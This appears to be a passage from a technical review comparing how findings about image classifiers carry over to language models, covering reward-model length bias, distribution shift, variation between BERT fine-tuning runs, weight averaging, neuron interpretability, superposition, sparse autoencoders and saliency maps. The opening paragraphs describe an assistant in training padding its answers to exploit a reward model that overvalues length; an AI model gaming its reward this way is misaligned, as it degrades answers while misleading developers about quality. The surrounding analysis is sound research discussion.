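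Length and agreement are more like negation words than image backgrounds, because they can be relevant to which answer is better. A longer answer may be better because it includes a necessary warning, and agreeing with a user who is right is correct. A reward model that ignored either feature would sometimes choose the worse answer, so simply penalising length is a crude remedy.

The problem is worse with a reward model than in any of the classification tests, because an assistant in training changes its answers to raise its score, while the birds in a test set stay the same whatever the classifier gets wrong. If the reward model overvalues length, the answers get longer until many of them are padded. Answers whose length doesn't match their quality may be rare in the original comparisons, but training against the reward model makes them common.

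The encoder experiments suggest some changes to reward model training, though this is an extrapolation. Developers could collect more pairs in which the shorter or less agreeable answer is better, since BERT and the vision transformers both depended on counterexamples to the spurious pattern. They could also refit the reward model's last layer on a small set balanced between pairs where the longer answer wins and pairs where the shorter one does. This would take little compute, but it would work only if the earlier layers already represent quality separately from length. The length of training may matter too. Developers often train reward models for only about one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting, whereas BERT needed about ten passes to learn all it could from its rare counterexamples.

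## Do models trained on the same data generalise alike?

A developer who tests a model and later retrains it on the same data usually expects the new version to behave like the old one. Research on image classifiers gave two reasons to expect this. Across thousands of models, accuracy on ordinary test pictures closely predicted accuracy on pictures from a new source. Researchers could also average the weights of several networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model without losing accuracy, which suggests the networks had learned much the same thing.

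### Accuracy on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models on image datasets. They tested each model on new pictures like its training data and on pictures that differed in some way, such as satellite photographs from later years. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models fell almost on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on original data) + b

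Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function also used in randomized smoothing, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies bunch together. The numbers a and b depend on the two datasets but are the same for every model on the line.

R² measures how closely points follow a line, with 1 for a perfect fit. It was 0.995 for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on a newly collected version of that dataset, and 0.984 for the satellite photographs. Neural networks and much older methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training picture, lay on the same line. Training for longer or on more of the same data only moved a model along the line.

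A toy model suggests why. Suppose there are two classes, whose features are normally distributed around μ and −μ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has

accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

Now let the new data multiply μ by α and σ by γ, and also push the class averages a distance β in a random direction Δ. The formula becomes

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ/‖θ‖

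When there are many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given classifier's weights, so the last term nearly vanishes. Every classifier then lies close to a line with slope α/γ. If that slope is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 88%, and one with 99% falls to about 95%.

But Miller and colleagues point out that the line can break down if someone who knows the classifiers chooses a direction that makes the last term large. By the same reasoning, the line should be least reliable for tests designed to expose a particular shortcut.

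The linear relationship also fails for some image datasets that were not designed to mislead models. When models were tested on spotting tumours in tissue slides, those with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The linear fit was also poor (R² of 0.44) when the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

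### Question answering follows the line

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on text a year before the large vision study, in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They took more than 100 models from the public leaderboard for SQuAD, a test in which models find answers to questions in Wikipedia passages. Paid workers wrote new questions about passages from four sources, following nearly the same procedure used for SQuAD. The F1 score measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a person's answer.

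| Source of new passages | R² | Slope | Models' average drop | People's average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 0.97 | 1.02 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 0.90 | 1.19 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.89 | 1.36 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

So the vision finding carries over to this task. The fits for Reddit and Amazon are looser on raw scores, but R² for Amazon rises to 0.94 on the Φ⁻¹ scale used in the vision study. A slope above 1 means better models lost less. On Amazon reviews, an older model fell from 77 to 56, while a large BERT model fell only from 93 to 81. People's scores hardly changed, so the new questions can't simply have been harder.

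Extra training data had uneven effects in both language and vision. Among question-answering models trained on five datasets besides SQuAD, the best scored well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, but many others stayed close to it. In vision, pretraining on ImageNet moved models to a different line for wildlife photographs but not for satellite photographs.

### Tests that break the line

The SQuAD experiment changed only the source of the passages. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for larger changes. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets chosen partly because models did badly on them. They varied model size, training time, the amount of data and the number of trainable weights, then compared accuracy on the original and shifted data.

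For judging sentiment and finding names in text, the relation was linear, as in vision. For question answering, scores on the new data rose slowly at first and then much faster. This needn't contradict the SQuAD result, because most of the leaderboard models already scored above 77 and may all have been on the steep part of the curve.

On natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI, models first got worse on the shifted tests as their MultiNLI accuracy rose, and only later got better. Even a model with 89% accuracy on MultiNLI scored 36% on ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool earlier models, where guessing would score about 33%. On one toxicity detection test, which used comments that a program had altered to fool a classifier, the models that were most accurate on ordinary comments did worst.

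Yuan and colleagues think that models first learn a shortcut such as word overlap, which raises their accuracy on MultiNLI and lowers it on tests where the shortcut fails. The models recover on those tests only later, when they have learned enough of the real task. This would explain the V shape, although the experiment didn't measure which rule each model was using.

Other results also vary by task. *GLUE-X* (2022) found a roughly linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy overall, but an extremely weak one for two tasks that ask whether two texts mean the same thing. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) notes that the two accuracies can move in opposite directions under the severe shifts researchers use for language inference, while the shifts they use for question answering are milder. It also cites a subset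 of the image dataset CIFAR-10 on which the classifiers that do best overall do worst. The kind of shift therefore seems to matter more than whether the input is text or images.

"Severe" is a weak explanation, though, because people tend to call a shift severe after seeing models fail on it. A better criterion, based on the toy model, is whether someone built the test around a weakness of the models. ANLI and the altered comments meet this criterion, but New York Times articles don't.

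More recent language models are no easier to predict. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned generative models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on language inference, using up to 128 examples, and tested them on seven other datasets during training. Better models tend to do better everywhere, so the researchers first removed that effect. For each dataset d, they fitted a curve f that predicts the score from accuracy on the original task, and kept the remainder:

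remainder on d = score on d − f(score on the original task)

They then checked whether the remainders on two datasets rose and fell together. Some pairs did, while others moved in opposite directions, and the same pair could behave differently in another model. Larger models showed no clearer pattern. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86% on MultiNLI after training on a similar dataset, but 50% on the word-order test PAWS, which is no better than guessing. A good result on one diagnostic test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another, at least for this task and such small training sets.

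### One hundred copies of BERT

All these comparisons involve models that differ in size, design or amount of training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) removed those differences in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the new last layer.

On ordinary MultiNLI examples, the copies behaved almost identically. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average. The researchers then tested them on HANS, where word overlap and similar shortcuts mislead models. The copies were still fairly consistent on five of its six main categories. In the sixth, the second sentence reuses the first one's words but doesn't follow from it, and accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. For pairs that swap subject and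 object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models fail in different ways because the data barely favour one rule over another, whereas models trained on a dataset that clearly rewards a shortcut should all learn it and fail in the same way.

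MultiNLI seems to have both problems. Most copies did worse than guessing on the word-overlap pairs, so they shared a tendency to rely on the shortcut. But Tu and colleagues found that very few training pairs contradict the shortcut. A copy could get all of them wrong and lose less than 0.2 percentage points of training accuracy, so the strength of the tendency depends largely on chance.

### Averaging two networks

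The variation among the BERT copies could be a matter of degree, or the copies could have settled on distinct solutions. One way to find out is to mix their weights. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two networks with the same architecture, linear interpolation gives

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1

At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two originals. A loss barrier is a rise in loss between the two ends, measured as the largest value of

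L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

If both networks have a loss of 0.4 and their average has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.5. Networks with no barrier between them are called linearly connected, and people often picture them as lying in the same basin of a landscape whose height is the loss.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes the evidence from vision. Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network were linearly connected, whereas classifiers trained from scratch had barriers between them even when they started from the same random weights. Wortsman and colleagues (2022) used this to improve image classifiers by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions, but the method worked less well for text classifiers.

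Juneja and colleagues interpolated between pairs of fine-tuned BERT language models. They used the 100 MultiNLI copies, 100 models trained on the Quora question pairs (QQP) and 48 trained on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. They grouped the models by the barriers between them, without using any diagnostic test, and then compared the groups' average scores.

| Training task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
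|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Ordinary examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MultiNLI | HANS, word overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary examples (F1) | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| QQP | PAWS (F1) | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | Sentences from familiar sources | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Sentences from new sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The CoLA scores are correlations with the correct labels, where 1 is perfect.

The clearest result comes from MultiNLI, where the 12 models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The larger cluster used grammatical structure but relied too much on a different shortcut, treating any complete clause inside a sentence as true. For example, such a model may infer from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. Models that avoided this mistake tended to be in the bag-of-words cluster, so neither cluster had properly learned the task.

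For the other two tasks, the match between clusters and rules is weaker. The QQP clusters differ by only about a point on PAWS, and ordinary QQP scores separate them more cleanly than PAWS does. Juneja and colleagues accept that sensitivity to word order may not be the right way to describe that split. On CoLA, the smaller cluster is a single model, so although it did better than all the others on sentences from new sources, it can't establish a pattern.

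They also followed the QQP models during fine-tuning. Models near the border between clusters sometimes crossed into the better one, while those deep inside either cluster moved further in. This suggests that more training wouldn't help a model deep in the worse cluster, but these runs made only three passes over the data, and Tu and colleagues had found that accuracy on HANS kept improving for much longer.

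### Text or training?

Juneja and colleagues suggest that the barriers may be partly due to text itself. An image classifier can do well by combining local textures and curves, but grammar applies to a whole sentence at once, so a network either uses that structure or doesn't. Their own further experiments, which kept the task and sentences the same, point more towards training. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, and its fine-tuned copies did much better on the word-overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters, although barriers of a similar size remained. With BERT, the barriers became far smaller when the researchers trained the new last layer by itself before fine-tuning the whole network.

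The vision studies may also have missed similar differences, because they rarely used tests as targeted as HANS. D'Amour and colleagues, who came closest, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times from scratch and fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from one pretrained checkpoint. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

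| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Image models show the same pattern as BERT. Training runs with nearly identical accuracy on ordinary pictures differed up to about 20 times as much on some altered ones, and accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly predicted which runs would do well on the altered ones. The same researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Two of the copies had almost the same calibration on photographs from familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on photographs from a new camera.

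Small differences between training runs can be luck. To check for this, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times and split the test pictures in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so the runs were almost equally good on familiar data. Real differences between runs did appear under distribution shift.

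The spread is still far wider for text. On the word-overlap pairs, the standard deviation between BERT copies works out at about 12 percentage points, compared with at most 2.4 in the table. The comparison isn't fair, though, because those pairs all depend on one rule. A copy that adopts the rule changes its answers to many pairs at once, whereas pixelation affects pictures in many different ways. Accuracy can vary as widely in vision, as it did on the tumour slides, though those models also differed in architecture.

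A closer match would be to fine-tune one pretrained image network 100 times on the birds with misleading backgrounds, then check whether loss barriers separate the copies that rely on the background from those that don't. Juneja and colleagues propose looking for such basins in image classifiers. If they exist, the apparent difference between vision and text would be largely due to researchers' choice of tests.

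The text results partly support Steinhardt's view that networks go wrong in only a few ways. The 100 copies of BERT differed mainly in how much they relied on word overlap. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI was too low to test his further claim that accurate networks mostly behave as intended. But the spread between the copies shows that one run's result on a diagnostic test can be a poor predictor of the next run's.

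### Merging language models

Developers now often merge language models by averaging the weights of versions fine-tuned from one base model. Successful merges don't contradict the BERT result, because most of those models would have merged well too. Of the MultiNLI models, 88 were in one cluster and 12 in the other, so two chosen at random come from the same cluster 79% of the time. The risk of mixing clusters grows with the number of models, and five chosen at random would include models from both nearly half the time.

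There is little direct evidence on how far this applies to current models. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) report that research on low-loss paths between networks still concentrates on classifiers, mostly of small images. They found such paths for an image generator and for a small model that matches images with captions. But the paths are curved, and finding them required repeated retraining, so they don't show that simply averaging the networks' weights would work. BERT illustrates the difference between having a curved path and being able to average weights, since Juneja and colleagues could also join its two MultiNLI clusters by a curved path on which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant.

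Yao and colleagues note that straight low-loss paths between two networks usually appear when the networks share the early part of their training, or after one network's neurons are reordered to match the other's. The BERT copies shared all of their pretraining and still had loss barriers between them, and the reordering method that Juneja's group tried made no changes. Sharing a base model therefore doesn't guarantee that two models can be merged safely.

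There are two reasons to expect fewer problems with current language models. They have much more pretraining than BERT, and RoBERTa's results suggest that this helps. Fine-tuning also usually keeps the pretrained output layer, which removes one of the two sources of randomness in the BERT experiment. The other source, the order of the training examples, remains. It was the only difference between the CoLA models, and one of them still ended up cut off from the rest.

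Before merging models, a developer can measure the loss at several points between their weights. The developer can also run diagnostic tests on each model, since ordinary accuracy differed by only half a point between the two MultiNLI clusters. Training any new last layer before the rest of the model should lower the loss barriers between models, but it makes the models more alike, which leaves less to gain from merging them.

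## Do interpretability findings from image networks hold in language models?

Two copies of BERT can score the same on ordinary sentences and still follow different rules, so accuracy alone doesn't show what a network has learned. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the network's internals. They did much of their early work on image classifiers, where they studied single neurons and used two kinds of pictures to show a network's behaviour. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that affected the answer, and a feature visualisation is an image computed to activate a chosen neuron.

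### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. InceptionV1 is a convolutional classifier from 2014, trained on ImageNet. One of its early layers has ten neurons that fire in response to curves, each most strongly for curves at a different angle.

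Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves rather than something that tends to appear with them. Four came from testing the neurons with pictures. The researchers looked at the photographs that activated each neuron, drew artificial curves, rotated photographs until one neuron stopped firing and its neighbour started, and computed images that would activate each neuron most strongly. The other three came from the weights. The connections into each neuron form a readable method for detecting curves, and the later neurons that use its output respond to circles and spirals. The researchers could also set the weights by hand, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, showed that their handmade curve neurons approximate the learned ones across a range of angles and sizes.

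For *Curve Detectors*, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by eye, without seeing how strongly a particular neuron had responded to them. The images that activated it most were reliably curves at the expected angle. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for about 55% of the neuron's total activation over the dataset. Many of the remaining images contained faint curves that the labeller had missed. Some drawn curves raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. But barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so even this well-understood neuron is fragile in the way that whole classifiers are.

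Olah and colleagues made two broader claims. The first was that neurons form circuits, small groups whose connections carry out an understandable step. In the curve circuit, for example, the positive weights from an earlier curve detector to a later one are laid out along a curve. The second was that similar features and circuits recur across networks. They had seen curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it covered only a couple of simple features.

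Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, make circuits hard to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can interpret it on its own. A circuit in InceptionV1 suggests how such neurons may arise. One neuron detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom with windows at the top, and the next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

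### Neurons in language models

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Early research supported the claim about circuits in the attention layers, where researchers found "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If a story has mentioned "Aunt Sally", they help the model predict "Sally" the next time it reaches "Aunt".

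The MLP layers, which contain the neurons, were much harder to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wrote that polysemantic neurons seemed "especially severe" in language models. They tried to reduce the problem by changing the function that produces the activations. Their replacement multiplies each neuron's total by its softmax share:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

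This makes the neurons in a layer suppress one another. Totals of (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature spread over many neurons is therefore weakened much more than a feature that has one neuron to itself.

To measure the effect, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a modified one of the same size, at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They had a minute or two per neuron to read about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, and they marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the modified ones. With 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily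 be chance.

Used alone, the new function made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a step that rescales each layer's activations restored the performance but also let faint, spread-out features back in. When the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", unrelated text was much more common after the rescaling, especially where the neuron fired weakly. They concluded that the new function might make some features readable by hiding others. They later became more pessimistic about their rating method, because a neuron that has one meaning when it fires strongly may have several when it fires weakly.

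These results are weaker evidence of a difference between images and text than they appear. Nobody applied the same blinded rating to an image classifier, so "especially severe" describes the researchers' experience, not a measured gap. The ratings also depended on the rater, with one of the three finding about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable and the other two about 40%. A new activation function greatly changed the share of interpretable neurons in models trained on the same text, so the text can't be the only thing that determines how interpretable neurons are. Size seems to matter less, because the share for ordinary models was about the same at 1 layer as at 64.

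Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched more systematically in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict each of more than 100 labelled properties of text, such as being in French or being a verb, from at most k neurons. If one neuron is enough, the property may have its own neuron, but if the classifier needs several, the information may be spread across them.

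The answer depended on the layer. In the early layers, researchers looked for neurons that detect two-word phrases such as "social security", which means something different from its separate words. They found many that fired on one phrase but not on its individual words. When tested on far more text, however, each neuron also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding together the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because few other phrases made all three fire.

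In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to have a single meaning, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Switching off the French neuron in the smallest model raised the loss on French passages by 8% and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, switching off one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but some features split across several more specialised neurons, and others did not change with size. The vision finding therefore carries over in that these language models, like InceptionV1, contain both readable and polysemantic neurons.

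### How a network can store more features than it has neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents each feature as a direction, a particular mixture of neurons, so that it can store more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that tiny networks learn to do this when features are rare.

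The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and only one number to store them in. The network can store the difference, h = x₁ − x₂, and read the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8, and the network correctly reads back 0.8 and 0. If x₂ is instead 0.5, h is 0.3, and the network reads back 0.3 and 0, so it gets both features wrong. Storing the difference therefore fails only when both features are present.

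The alternative is to store only x₁ and always guess the average for x₂. The table compares the average squared error of the two methods, added over both features. It assumes the features occur independently and that a feature, when present, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

| How often each feature occurs | Both share one number | Only x₁ stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.083 |
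| 50% | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 10% | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 1% | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

Sharing is four times worse when both features are always present, but about a hundred times better when each occurs 1% of the time, because the two then almost never occur together.

Larger cases work similarly. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two numbers. When the features were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. If one of those five features has the value 1, its two neighbours appear to have the value 0.31 and the far two −0.81. ReLU removes the negative values. Subtracting 0.31 from everything first also removes the 0.31 values, but it weakens the reading for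 the real feature.

This false signal is called interference. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap between directions as the harmful kind, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes ReLU as essential because it suppresses small amounts of interference. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition is never worthwhile in a network without such a function. A network that stores features in n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

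### Does text invite more superposition?

By this reasoning, superposition should be most useful where features are numerous and rare, and text has many such features. The best-studied curve neuron fires at 11% of positions in photographs, while a phrase such as "prime factors" makes up a minute fraction of ordinary text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows 2.5 billion pairs, far more than any layer has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues point out that only one pair can end at any given position, so features for two different pairs can never occur together there. This rules out the case in the table where sharing fails.

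They looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Neurons that handle superposition well should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, so that they fire only when several signals add up. This pattern was far more common in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest, as expected if the early layers combine tokens into words and phrases. An image classifier doesn't have to do anything comparable, because its input isn't split into arbitrary pieces.

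However, images contain rare features too. Most positions in a photograph have no dog head, and InceptionV1 mixed cars with dogs even though it had a neuron dedicated to cars one layer earlier. The argument implies a difference of degree, which existing comparisons can't measure because the language models were also transformers, used different activation functions and had far more training data. A better-controlled test would apply the same rating method to a vision transformer and a language transformer of similar size. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of their toy networks' behaviour would appear in real ones.

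Some polysemantic neurons may have nothing to do with superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe models that they trained so that only one neuron could fire at a time. This rules out superposition, yet the neurons still had several meanings. They explain why with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of

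¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If a neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This is lower than the loss with a single-meaning neuron, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. The calculation relies on cross-entropy loss, which image classifiers also use, so this cause of polysemantic neurons isn't specific to text.

### Sparse autoencoders

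These failed attempts persuaded Bricken and colleagues to stop redesigning models and to analyse finished ones instead. If features are mixtures of neurons, a second network might learn to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations x from one layer and rewrites it as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. The autoencoder computes the strengths with one layer of weights and a ReLU. Training adjusts all of this to lower

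‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first part of the training objective rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalises using many features at once. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activations by activating every feature slightly, and its features would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They collected 8 billion sets of activations and trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features, focusing on one with 4,096. They argue that its typical feature is interpretable and that its features explain a substantial part of what the layer does.

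They deliberately chose a simple autoencoder over stronger mathematical methods. A stronger method might recover information from the activations that the model cannot use, whereas an autoencoder has about the same power as one of the model's own layers. But they had no satisfactory measure of how well the autoencoder was working. A low reconstruction error shows that the features can rebuild the activations, but the model may use different features.

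### The method returns to vision

Researchers had developed these tools largely because neurons in language models were hard to interpret. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied them to the network where the neuron studies had begun. There were gaps between the angles that the network's ten curve neurons covered, where none of them fired strongly. The original researchers had attributed these gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles.

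Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and tested their features with the same drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others filled several of the gaps. One double-curve neuron separated mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. As Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the double feature weakened and the single ones grew stronger, which suggests that the double feature was left over from an imperfect separation. Another neuron, which the original researchers could not classify, separated into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripes.

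Even the best-understood part of a vision network contained features that people missed when they looked at one neuron at a time. This narrows the gap between vision and language models, since image networks looked tidy partly because researchers studied the neurons that were easy to read. Gorton presents the results as examples, not as a survey of the whole network, and compares the features with single neurons but not with random mixtures of neurons.

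### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

Random mixtures are a hard comparison to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which either the directions or the weights that detect the features keep their random starting values. One test replaces a language model's activations with the autoencoder's copy and measures how much the model's predictions change. The partly random versions did only modestly worse than the trained autoencoders. A version whose directions could move slightly from their random starting points matched the trained autoencoders and sometimes beat them.

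Another test predicts a labelled property of the text from the five most useful features. The partly random versions were only 3% to 8% behind the fully trained ones. If an autoencoder can score this well with directions that were not fitted to the model, a good score is poor evidence that it has found the model's own features. Individual learned features may still be meaningful, and researchers can test one by changing it and observing what the model does. Single neurons in image networks passed a random control more convincingly, because most concept detectors vanished when Bau and colleagues mixed the neurons. However, the two studies measured different things.

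Practical usefulness is another problem. In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that simple classifiers using a model's raw activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers restricted to sparse autoencoder features. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Its leader, Neel Nanda, later gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describing a wider shift towards problems that researchers can test on current models.

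Other researchers continue to use sparse autoencoders. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, presents them as a main tool for separating mixed features. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained them on the image-reading parts of two vision-language models in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. The method seems most useful for suggesting what a network might represent. Anyone relying on a feature, for instance to detect deception, needs to compare it with a simple classifier and a random baseline.

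### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

A saliency map explains one answer instead of one neuron. The basic version scores each part of the input by how much a tiny change there would alter the model's score for its answer:

importance of xᵢ = ∂(score of the answer) / ∂xᵢ

For a picture, the scores form a map that is brightest where the pixels matter most. These maps are noisy, so researchers developed variants of the method. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one.

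A saliency map that highlights the dog in a photograph may not show what the classifier has learned, because a simple edge detector also highlights the dog's outline without using the classifier at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested for this by replacing the classifier's trained weights with random ones and computing the map again. The network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that depended on what it had learned should have changed completely. Some methods passed, including the basic gradient, but others, such as guided backpropagation, produced maps that hardly changed.

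Text needs an extra step because the gradient gives a separate score for each number in a word's embedding. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, multiplied each number by its gradient and added up the results to get one score per word. They then tested the three methods on a transformer language model and on two older designs that read text one word at a time, the LSTM and the QRNN.

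People can draw a box around the dog in a photograph, but nobody has marked which words a language model should use for its next prediction. Ding and Koehn used grammar to decide which words should matter. After "The bride examined the son for injuries because", a model that predicts "she" should depend more on "bride" than on "son". They gave each model a new last layer that predicted only the pronoun's gender, so that other reasons for choosing a word wouldn't affect the scores. An interpretability method passed if the noun it scored highest had the gender that the model predicted. They ran a similar test with singular and plural verbs.

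They also checked whether a map stayed the same when it should. In one check, they swapped words without affecting the grammar, for example "nun" for "woman". In the other, they trained a smaller model to imitate the original and compared the two models' maps. The table shows results for the pronoun sentences. The last two columns are correlations for cases in which the model predicted a female pronoun, where 1 means identical maps.

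| Model | Method | Right noun scored highest | Words swapped | Smaller copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Basic gradient | 40% | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 98% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 88% | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Transformer | Basic gradient | 78% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 99% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 81% | 0.54 | 0.31 |

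The basic gradient did worse than chance on the LSTM, since guessing would find the right noun half the time. SmoothGrad found the right noun 98% of the time on the same model, but its maps had almost nothing in common with those from a copy with one fewer layer. A map can therefore match human intuition without giving a stable account of how the model works. Adebayo and colleagues warned of the same problem for images.

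Earlier research on images found that both SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients made saliency maps more consistent when the input changed slightly. In language models they often didn't, and the best method depended on the architecture. SmoothGrad usually did best on the transformer but was usually the least consistent on the QRNN. Since all of these models process text, the type of input alone can't explain the differences between them.

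Ding and Koehn changed a model as little as possible and checked that the saliency map stayed the same, whereas Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model and checked that the map changed. A method that always highlighted the rarest word would give consistent maps for a model and its copy, but it would fail the randomisation test. Consistency is therefore not enough, and a developer who wants to use saliency maps on a language model should run both kinds of check on that model.

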